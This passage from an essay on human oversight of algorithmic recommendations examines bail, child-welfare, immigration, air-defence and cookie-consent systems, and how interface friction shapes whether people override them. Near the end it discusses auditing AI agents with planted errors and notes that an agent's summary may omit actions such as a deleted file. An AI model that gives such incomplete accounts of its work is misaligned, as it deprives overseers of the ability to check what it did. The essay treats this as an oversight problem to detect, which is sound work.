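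Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for regional differences in trends. She measured who stayed in jail rather than who had to pay, so both findings may be right. Even so, having to give a reason evidently didn't stop judges from departing unevenly. A reason such as "flight risk" sounds acceptable in any single case, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases. We don't know whether the gap would have been wider if judges had not had to give a reason.

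### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, people phone a hotline to report that a child may be at risk. A worker then decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since 2016, software has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker who thinks this is unnecessary needs a supervisor's approval to close the report. Getting approval takes more effort than typing a reason into a text box, and the worker has to persuade the supervisor.

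A technical fault that displayed the wrong score for some reports made it possible to test whether workers could tell good scores from bad ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Workers had the caller's account and the family's history, so they could often see that a score didn't fit.

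This is encouraging because it means people can still catch errors when an override takes extra effort. It doesn't show whether the approval step helped or did harm. The same workers might have caught more errors without it, and nobody tested this by randomly assigning some reports to a version with no supervisor.

The workers' departures had the opposite racial effect to the Kentucky judges'. Cheng and colleagues, in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), compared four years of decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the scores alone. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families faced investigation was 9 percentage points with the workers' decisions, and would have been 20 under the scores. The effect on accuracy was less clear. The county objected that the comparison was hypothetical, since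 it had never meant the software to decide alone.

The Associated Press reported in 2022 that workers disagreed with the scores about a third of the time. Some of those disagreements did not need a supervisor, because workers could also choose to investigate a report with a low score.

Officials elsewhere have departed far less often. From 2014, Polish job centres used a questionnaire and an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures reported by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation attributed this to lack of time, fear of a supervisor's reaction and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government scrapped it the following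 year.

The hotline workers in Pittsburgh had to make a judgement about every call anyway, and had a detailed account to compare with the score. A Polish job-centre clerk with a queue had little reason to form an independent view about which of three groups somebody belonged in. The Polish figure therefore doesn't prove that changing a result was harder there than in Pittsburgh.

### Why make people explain a departure?

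The best argument for requiring reasons only for departures comes from the Kentucky judges. If officials can ignore a common standard without explanation, two people in the same position may be treated differently because one official is harsher or prejudiced. Having to explain makes an arbitrary departure more awkward. The explanation also gives a higher court or a manager something to examine, and the person affected a stated ground to challenge on appeal.

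English law follows this logic for published policies. In *Lumba*, a 2011 case about immigration detention, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that officials must follow their department's published policy unless they have good reason not to. People can then rely on the policy when they make plans and complain if an official disregards it.

Neither half of the argument applies easily to IPIC. The Home Office keeps important parts of its rules secret, so a migrant cannot rely on them. In *Lumba*, the Home Office had been detaining foreign prisoners under a secret policy that contradicted its published one, and the court held that this was unlawful. A duty to explain departures from a rule protects people only if the rule is a good starting point, and outsiders will find that hard to judge if they can't read the rule.

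The argument about bias also depends on whether the bias comes from officials' discretion or from the scores. In Kentucky, discretion seems to have worsened the treatment of Black defendants, so a stronger duty to explain might have helped them. In Allegheny County, workers' discretion offset a disparity that the scores would have produced. Making it harder for workers to depart from a high score could have led to more investigations of Black families.

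The table compares what a departure does to the person concerned.

| System | What the recommendation favours | What a departure usually means for the person | What the official must do to depart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail, low or moderate risk | Release without payment | A demand for money, and jail if they can't pay | Give a spoken reason |
| IPIC | Considering immigration action | No action, at least for now | Explain the rejection |
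| Allegheny hotline, highest scores | Investigating the family | No investigation, which spares the parents but could leave a child in danger | Get a supervisor's approval |

The defendant who loses out gets a reason under the Kentucky rule, but under IPIC's rule reasons mostly go to people the official decided to leave alone, who have nothing to complain about. A migrant who faces action gets no reason from the official who accepted the recommendation. In the hotline's case, two people have opposing interests, so the county can't decide who needs protecting just by asking what the family would prefer.

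### An accepted recommendation needs a reason too

A defender of IPIC's design could reply that an accepted recommendation already has a reason, the rule that produced it, and that only a rejection adds a new judgement that needs explaining. This is fair up to a point. An official who enforces a published rule requiring people to report to an office once a month shouldn't have to justify the rule each time.

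But accepting a recommendation also means judging that the rule fits this person. It may not fit if the record is out of date or the person is ill. Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records held a wrong name, photograph or immigration status. To contest a mistake like that, the person needs to know which facts the official relied on, not just that the software recommended the decision.

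In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected that a judge had sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a judge who considers such a score must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Judges must therefore give reasons of their own even when they agree with the software.

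In US federal courts, sentencing guidelines recommend a range for each offender. The judge must tell the offender the reasons for any sentence, even one within the range. A sentence outside the range needs more specific reasons, in writing, so departing from the guidelines still takes more work than following them.

Another option is to require reasons for certain outcomes, whatever the software recommended. New Jersey judges who order someone detained before trial must give their reasons in writing, even if the risk assessment supports detention. Canada's immigration department has a similar rule based on the outcome. It does not allow tools to refuse applications automatically, according to *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024). Software can still influence refusals, because an official may refuse an application that the software flagged for extra scrutiny.

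If the Home Office adopted this approach, its officials would have to explain a decision to act against someone but not a decision not to act. This would reverse the friction, making k negative in the model, and an official in a hurry might let through cases that called for action. That is a real drawback, and a government that wants strict enforcement would presumably object to it. Requiring reasons for both decisions would avoid this problem but require more writing.

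For some decisions, the extra writing would take little time. According to Home Office figures cited by Computer Weekly, officials used the ankle-tag tool for more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. Two minutes of writing for each would take about three-quarters of an hour a day across the whole department, which is not excessive when each review decides whether someone wears a GPS tag for another three months. If IPIC really only puts files in order, written reasons for every acceptance would be harder to justify, and the department could check a sample of acceptances instead. If an acceptance later leads to action against someone, officials could give their reasons then.

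Officials might write "recommendation appropriate" in the box every time. A stock phrase would be less useful to the person than a real reason, but a lawyer could still point out that it does not address the client's medical records. The person first has to know that there is something to challenge. Schwarzmann, who represents migrants, had never had a client whom the Home Office told about its use of such a tool. She recommends that the government notify people, explain how it used the software, and let them appeal at every stage where it is used.

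## Consent, veto and time limits in military systems

An air defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire at an object flying towards its radar, whereas an immigration caseworker who is unsure about a recommendation can usually leave the file until morning. If the crew does not decide in time, a system that requires the crew's consent will not fire, but one that fires unless vetoed will.

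### When nobody answers in time

Engineers call consent designs "management by consent" and veto designs "management by exception". They often place both on a ten-step scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. The scale runs from step 1, where the person does everything without help, to step 10, where the computer acts without any input from the person. The table shows the middle steps of a later version, used in Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

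| Step | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | The action has already happened |

Consent is step 5 and veto is step 6. A countdown makes delay equal to refusal under consent and to acceptance under veto.

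Suppose an operator gets 100 recommendations to fire, 20 of them wrong, with ten seconds for each. The operator never misjudges a case but finishes only 70 in time. If the other 30 have the same error rate, 6 are wrong and 24 are right. Under veto the system fires on all 30, including the 6 it shouldn't, while under consent it fires on none and misses 24 real targets.

More generally, let q be the share of wrong recommendations among those the operator doesn't finish reviewing. As before, A is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation and R is the loss from rejecting a right one. Veto does less harm than consent when q is below R/(A + R), which is also the earlier model's threshold for declining when declining takes no extra effort. In the example, veto is better unless a wrongful shot is more than four times as bad as a missed target. But the unfinished cases probably aren't typical.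 Confusing cases take longest, and their recommendations are probably wrong more often, which counts against veto.

Extra work for each refusal also leaves less time for other decisions, even if it makes officers no more reluctant to refuse. Suppose an officer receives 60 proposals in an hour, 10 of them wrong, and needs a minute to judge each one. If refusing is instant, the officer can judge them all. If each refusal takes three more minutes to write up, the officer gets through only 40, and the remaining 20 include about 3 wrong ones and 17 right ones. The 3 wrong ones go ahead if proposals proceed unless vetoed, while the 17 right ones lapse if proposals require consent.

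Under veto, the person also has to choose when to step in. Stopping the system early means acting on little evidence, but waiting for more may leave too little time to stop it. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, explored this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, under proposed rules that would give aircraft more freedom in their flight paths.

### Consent without understanding

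In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents said they preferred consent, most commonly because it left them in control. Their preference shifted towards veto when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. But a pilot who is short of time is also the least likely to notice that something needs stopping. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point.

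Requiring pilots to approve an action doesn't guarantee that they understand it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly.

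Pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. Olson and Sarter found that pilots did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. A pilot can find incompatible goals by reading the instruction carefully, but finding a faulty plan requires predicting what the automation will do, and an approval button doesn't help with that. The experiment tested only consent, so it doesn't show whether the same pilots would have caught more or fewer conflicts under veto.

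In 2002 Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper compared the two designs. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones under manual control, consent and veto. The software's advice was always right for one group and wrong 5% of the time for the other. Consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Ratings of workload, trust and situation awareness were less consistent, and depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice. With only twelve participants, some of whom never saw wrong advice, the study is limited evidence for using consent to control weapons.

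### Choosing a missile from a list

Cummings and Guerlain studied a planned version of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. Their prototype was a printed grid of missiles and targets that showed how long the operator had left to redirect each missile. Once that time ran out, the missile could no longer be sent to the new target, so waiting too long had the same effect as deciding not to redirect it.

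Sixty-four engineering students each chose a missile for a newly discovered target twice, once with a computer's ranking of three candidates and once without. For half of them, an intelligence report that the algorithm couldn't take into account made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

The ranking made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students who had it made more mistakes when its top choice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign of automation bias, a tendency to rely on automated advice despite contrary evidence. The support for that is weaker than it looks, because students who got the wrong ranking also had an intelligence report to deal with and might have made more mistakes even without a ranking. The statistical test was also meant for paired answers, although each student seems to have seen only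 one kind of ranking.

Still, their response to the result was sensible. In the next prototype, the computer would find the missiles that could reach the target and let the operator choose among them, with no recommendation to accept or reject.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the late 1970s, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

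When the U.S. Army introduced the Patriot missile system in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode, whose logic came from a system designed for nuclear war. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to handle every step. After using automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on it.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's descent matched the software's broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its symbol appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The aircraft didn't respond to the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query, probably because of a power failure its crew didn't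 know about.

The battery had no easy way to check. It lacked the codes for a second type of query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". But according to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide and launched this missile themselves. If they had waited a little longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it, which would probably have saved the aircraft.

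The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they believed that a missile was about to hit them. The earlier model assumed that a person feels the same share of both losses, which is clearly wrong here, since a mistaken refusal to fire would kill the crew. If both losses are 10, and the crew feel all of the loss from a mistaken refusal but half of the loss from hitting a friendly aircraft, they should hold fire only when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 10/15, or 67%. This calculation includes no friction from a text box or extra click. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures.

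Commanders then ordered launchers to standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. They seem to have wanted a second check before any shot. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

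An operator who did nothing prevented a shot while the launchers were on standby but allowed one once they were ready. Hawley writes that the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The director could have saved the F/A-18 only by leaving the launchers on standby or by recognising the mistake after the launch in time to abort the missile. A switch labelled "ready: will fire automatically" might have warned whoever carried out the order.

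Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command's investigation, released after more than 20 months, blamed operators. According to Hawley, an Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than at the time.

### What the Patriot numbers imply

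Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. The Defense Science Board reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one flight in 20,000. Because there were so few enemy missiles, even very rare misidentifications made up a large share of the engagements.

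The rule for unanswered recommendations would justify firing by default at an 18% error rate, unless hitting a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But that error rate combines different kinds of target. The system was right nine times out of ten when it identified a ballistic missile and fired, but wrong the only time it fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile. One case can't establish an error rate, but the British inquiry also concluded that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were far too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

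There was therefore a reasonable case for veto against ballistic missiles and consent against anti-radiation missiles. Hawley mainly criticised automatic mode for being mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence what the system did. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, although it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success overall.

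Giving operators more control helps only if they are ready to use it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to doubt that people could do this reliably. An operator running Patriot in automatic mode gets even less practice at stopping the system than a programmer gets at refusing an AI agent's commands, because the screen usually shows nothing that needs a response.

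After the second shootdown, the Air Force went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The rule resembled a hospital's hard stop. Hawley says that it in effect removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to request authorisation. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

### Do trained officers judge advice better?

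Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by matching its wings and tail to a guide. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer without giving a reason.

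Across all trials in the easier rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI and other differences. Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a good reason to trust it.

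Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. Skill at the task may also explain some of it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part of this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

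The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public, and concludes that training did not cure excessive distrust. This figure is probably misleading. The paper says it counted only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had it. The paper analyses 516, so it seems to have included nearly all of them and to have counted cadets as rejecting correct advice when their first answer was right and the AI agreed with it.

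### Maven and the speed of targeting

Newer military software also helps staff find and choose targets, well before anybody fires. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to identify possible targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

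These figures measure how fast information reaches an officer. Judging whether the officer can realistically refuse a recommendation also requires knowing how many steps approval and refusal take, whether refusal requires a reason, and whether the officer can defer the decision without losing the target. A refusal may also delay other people's work. If a rejected target needs another check, a staff of 20 has far fewer people to spare than a staff of 2,000, and an officer who knows this may hesitate to refuse.

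The level of confidence that commanders require can matter as well as the time operators spend on each decision. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to generate possible targets, had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong, and argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, making it easier for operators to refuse would have changed little, because an operator who followed the rules would have approved the same targets.

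### What US policy asks of an interface

The main US policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons' interfaces must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

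The feedback requirement addresses the kind of mistake that killed the F/A-18 pilot, since the tactical director did not realise what the batteries would do once their launchers were ready. But an interface could meet all three requirements and still make refusing much harder than approving. The directive also concerns weapons, so it applies less clearly to software that only suggests targets to an officer.

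General wording has failed before. Hawley says that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined, and that the people in charge considered it met if somebody was at the console.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require that people get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defences. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* gives the example of systems that intercept incoming projectiles.

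A fixed five-second minimum is easy to check and would prevent a designer from offering a veto that nobody could use, but five seconds is short. Kahn and colleagues gave their participants at least seven seconds to match three features of an aircraft, and the Patriot crew in Kuwait made its mistake with about a minute available. The system's default when time runs out matters at least as much as the length of the window, because if the system then fires, an operator who is still unsure has approved the shot.

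### What carries over from hospitals

The distinction between disagreeing and acting matters as much on a warship as in a clinic. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. An extra step for overriding the system might have saved the airliner. In the Patriot battery in Kuwait, where the system was wrong, the same step would have made it harder to save the Tornado.

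The Air Force's authorisation rule also held up urgent actions along with mistaken ones, much like the hard stops that harmed hospital patients. The finding that people keep more defaults when short of time may well apply to a crew with a minute to decide.

A doctor who chose "remind me next visit" on the kidney alert usually lost little by waiting, but an air defence operator can't delay an incoming missile. Pressing a "decide later" button would amount to choosing whatever the system does by default.

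Rank may change the effect of having to give a reason. The antibiotic alert seems to have worked because doctors cared what colleagues would think of a needless prescription. An officer may have to explain a refusal to the superior who wants the target struck, which could discourage justified refusals. If the superior will investigate every wrongful strike, the officer might refuse too often. The hospital trials can't show which pressure would be stronger on an officer.

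The first person to see that an attack is a mistake may lack the authority to stop it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the first clear warning from outside the ship came when a legal officer elsewhere in the strike group noticed that a supposed enemy missile had a friendly marking. Word then spread through command channels while the ship could still fire. The incident isn't known to have involved an AI recommendation, but a veto that only the person at the console could use would have the same weakness.

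Military systems, unlike hospital systems, face an enemy who studies them. If the enemy knows that a battery fires unless somebody objects, it can use decoys to make the battery waste missiles. If every shot needs approval, it can launch more missiles than the crew can respond to in time. The Defense Science Board accepted that a largely automatic design would be necessary against heavy attacks, even though it was a poor match for the war in Iraq. An error rate from a quiet month, or from an exercise with cooperative targets, may therefore be a poor guide to which default is safer once an enemy has had time to adapt.

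## Choosing where the effort falls: designs, tests and legal rules

No adversary is trying to deceive the water company's software, and its planners rarely have to answer within a minute. The company can compare several screen designs and test one before adopting it. Suppose its network has grown, and the planners now get 200 recommendations a day and reject 10 of them. Writing a useful reason for a rejection takes 90 seconds, including the thinking time that the keystroke model left out.

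### The staff time for written reasons

Requiring reasons only for rejections takes 10 × 90 seconds, or 15 minutes a day. Requiring them for all 200 decisions takes five hours, most of one person's working day. The company could instead require reasons for all rejections and a random 5% of the 190 acceptances, which would add nine or ten reasons a day.

| Decisions that need a reason | Reasons a day | Staff time a day |
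|---|---|---|
| Rejections only | 10 | 15 minutes |
| All decisions | 200 | 5 hours |
| Rejections and 5% of acceptances | 19.5 on average | About 30 minutes |
| 5% of all decisions | 10 on average | 15 minutes |

Sampling acceptances gives the company explanations for some decisions that would otherwise have none. If 4 of the 190 acceptances are wrong each day, the sample will include about one of them a week. That is too few to catch individual mistakes, but over several months the samples could reveal a rule that often produces bad advice, if somebody checks whether the sampled pumps needed replacing.

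The sample does little to even out the effort, though. Planners spend 90 seconds writing each time they reject a recommendation, but an average of only 4.5 seconds when they accept one, because just one in 20 acceptances requires a reason. Asking for reasons for 5% of all decisions would remove the difference and take no longer than asking only about rejections. But the company would then get a reason for a rejection only once every two days, and those reasons are often the quickest way to find a fault in the software.

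The screen shouldn't show in advance which decisions need a reason, or planners may take care over those and rush the rest. Even if the request is a surprise, a planner can invent a justification for something they clicked without reading.

### Evening out, postponing or passing on the effort

The cheapest design gives accepting and rejecting the same steps, with two plain buttons and neither pre-selected. It takes no staff time and makes rejecting a recommendation almost as easy as accepting it, but it gives planners no new reason to check the maintenance log. Rejecting can still take more work overall if accepted recommendations disappear from the list while rejected ones come back every morning.

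The company could instead let planners reject with one click and ask for their reasons at the end of the shift. They would still spend 15 minutes writing, but the writing would no longer take time away from the decisions. The officer in the previous section who had an hour for 60 proposals could have judged them all if allowed to write the reasons later.

By five o'clock, however, a planner may have forgotten why a reading looked odd. Many planners will ignore the list of missing reasons if they can, and if the company makes them complete it, they may reject fewer recommendations to keep the list short. The company could reduce the work by asking for reasons only when planners have rejected that type of recommendation several times that week.

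Another approach saves the effort for actions that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends "action gating", which requires explicit verification before an AI agent takes a consequential step. A company could require a written reason at that point. Approving an edit to a draft would take one click, but approving a payment or the deletion of a database would take a sentence or two. If one decision in 20 is irreversible, this also takes 15 minutes a day.

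Somebody has to list the irreversible actions in advance, and an agent may reach the same result as a listed action through several small steps that aren't on the list. Doing nothing can be irreversible too. The pump at station 14 could fail and flood the street if it is left in place, even though leaving it there seems cautious. The nearly hard-stop alert in Philadelphia did harm by delaying drugs that patients needed.

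A third button lets someone who is unsure pass the case to a specialist. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of this design at Michigan Medicine, a US health system. An alert appears when someone prescribes one of the newer blood thinners against the official instructions, for example at the wrong dose for the patient's kidney function. It explains the problem and recommends a change. Half of the prescribers, chosen at random, also get a button that asks a specialist pharmacist to review the case within three days.

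*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (Smith, Lanham and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot with 243 alerts and 134 prescribers. Prescribers changed the prescription after 34.2% of the alerts. The pilot wasn't designed to compare the two versions, so it doesn't show whether the button helped.

It does show why prescribers need a workable way to decline. Sixteen of the alerts (6.6%) were false because the software lacked part of the order. Most often, the prescriber had typed that part as ordinary text the software couldn't interpret, such as an instruction to take half a tablet.

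A referral takes up the specialist's time instead of the prescriber's. If staff referred 10 of 200 cases a day and each took ten minutes to review, specialists would spend 100 minutes a day on them. That is more than three times as long as it takes to write reasons for rejections and a 5% sample of acceptances. Staff may also refer a case just to clear the screen, because referring is easier than deciding.

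The designer also has to choose what happens while the case waits. In 57.6% of the pilot's alerts, the problem was too low a dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. If the original order stands for three days, the patient may have too little protection during that time.

### How to audit an interface

An auditor can start by timing how long it takes to accept and to reject a recommendation, from the moment it appears until the person has nothing left to do. Timing only to the first click would miss steps like the kidney alert's shopping cart. Logs of real use are better than keystroke estimates because they include hesitation and interruptions. The auditor should also check how much time people have to reverse each answer, and whether a rejection stops the action.

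Timing shows which answer is easier, but not whether people decide well. To test that, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output. The water company could add two false recommendations to each day's list, such as one to replace a pump that engineers fitted last week, and make sure accepting them never sends out a work order.

To count false alarms as well as missed errors, the company also has to check a sample of genuine recommendations to see how many sound ones the planners reject.

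A small sample can mislead the company about how many errors its planners catch. At two planted errors a day, collecting 20 takes ten working days. If planners catch 16 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100 over 50 days, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. Planting more errors each day would narrow the interval sooner, but planners who keep finding mistakes may become more suspicious than they are in ordinary work.

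If the auditor spreads the planted errors at random over the shift, the results can also show whether performance declines, for example when two planners start the day equally well but finish it differently.

| Part of the shift | Planted errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours, both planners | 80% | 2% | 2.9 |
| Last two hours, planner A | 50% | 0.2% | 2.9 |
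| Last two hours, planner B | 50% | 2% | 2.1 |

Both planners miss half the errors by the end of the day, but they need different help. By the signal-detection measure from the earlier section, planner A can still tell good recommendations from bad ones but has become more reluctant to reject, which a shorter route to rejection might solve. Planner B's judgement has deteriorated, so a break or a shorter shift is more likely to help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed canaries to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

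They also list warning signs that a company can find in its logs without planting anything. Reviewers may spend less time on each review while approving as often as before, spend no more time than usual on complicated actions, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to collect but ambiguous, because an experienced reviewer may have become faster without becoming careless.

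With AI agents, the auditor should also compare the summary the user sees with the raw record of the agent's actions, because even an attentive user can't catch a deleted file that the summary leaves out.

### Why a target for overrides defeats the measurement

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may use the data to judge staff. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people try to hit a target for it. The override rate is especially easy to manipulate.

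Suppose 12 of the day's 200 recommendations are wrong, and the planners' 10 rejections catch 8 of them. A manager who worries about rubber-stamping sets a target of 20 rejections. The planners can meet it by picking 10 more at random. Only 4 of the other 190 recommendations are wrong, so the extra rejections catch an error about once a week, and nearly all of the extra rejections leave a failing pump in place. The manager also can't use the rejection rate to tell whether anyone is reading the recommendations anymore, because the planners will produce 20 rejections either way.

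A hospital that wants a lower override rate can easily get one by adding trivial alerts. If doctors override 90 of 100 alerts and the hospital adds 100 more that everyone accepts, the override rate falls from 90% to 45%.

A fixed rejection target also penalises improvements to the software. If the water company repairs a faulty rule and wrong recommendations fall from 12 to 3, planners who must still reject 10 will have to reject at least 7 sound ones.

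A target for catching planted errors would be harder to meet without reading the recommendations, but planners might learn to recognise the planted errors or reject more recommendations overall. The company would therefore have to keep varying the errors and also count false alarms. It would probably get more reliable figures if it used the results to change the screen and the shifts rather than to appraise staff.

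### Where refusing must be as easy as accepting

Regulators have dealt with unequal effort most directly on cookie banners, which ask website visitors to accept small files that sites can use to track them for advertising. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, recommended in 2020 that refusing cookies be as simple as accepting them.

In January 2022 the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites made refusing cookies harder than accepting them, as DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reports. The CNIL reasoned that people expect to reach a website quickly, so a slower way to refuse pushes them towards consent, according to SCL's *French data protection regulator fines Google and Facebook*. JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022) reports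 that the CNIL cited research in which 93% of users never went past a banner's first window. The regulator gave the companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, after which they would owe €100,000 for each day of delay.

The CNIL fined Google again in September 2025, for €325 million. The fine covered both cookies and advertisements that Google had placed among Gmail users' messages without their consent (CNIL, *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails*, 2025). Until October 2023, people who created a Google account by the express route needed six clicks to refuse cookies for personalised advertising and two to accept them (Ravia and Hammer, *French Privacy Regulator Cracks Down on Google's and SHIEN's Use of Cookies*, 2025).

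Accepting and refusing cookies can take the same number of clicks even when refusing doesn't work, so an auditor who only counts clicks would miss the fault. The CNIL also fined the clothing retailer SHEIN €150 million. *French SA*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, reports that SHEIN's banner had a "Refuse all" button, but the site kept placing new cookies after people clicked it.

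California's "symmetry in choice" rule, explained in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024), bars businesses from making the path to the more private option longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. A choice between "Accept all" and "Decline all" meets the rule, but a choice between "yes" and "ask me later" does not. The design's effect matters, whatever the business intended. Agreement obtained through a manipulative design does not count as consent.

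Despite its name, the rule as worded allows a business to make sharing data harder than refusing to share it, but not the reverse.

### What happens when the reject button moves

Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six cookie banners on 3,947 people in France. Participants, who thought they were taking part in market research, had to look up product details on three invented shopping sites. When "accept" and "decline" had identical buttons on the first screen, 17% of participants refused cookies or customised their choice, compared with 4% when they had to open a second screen to decline.

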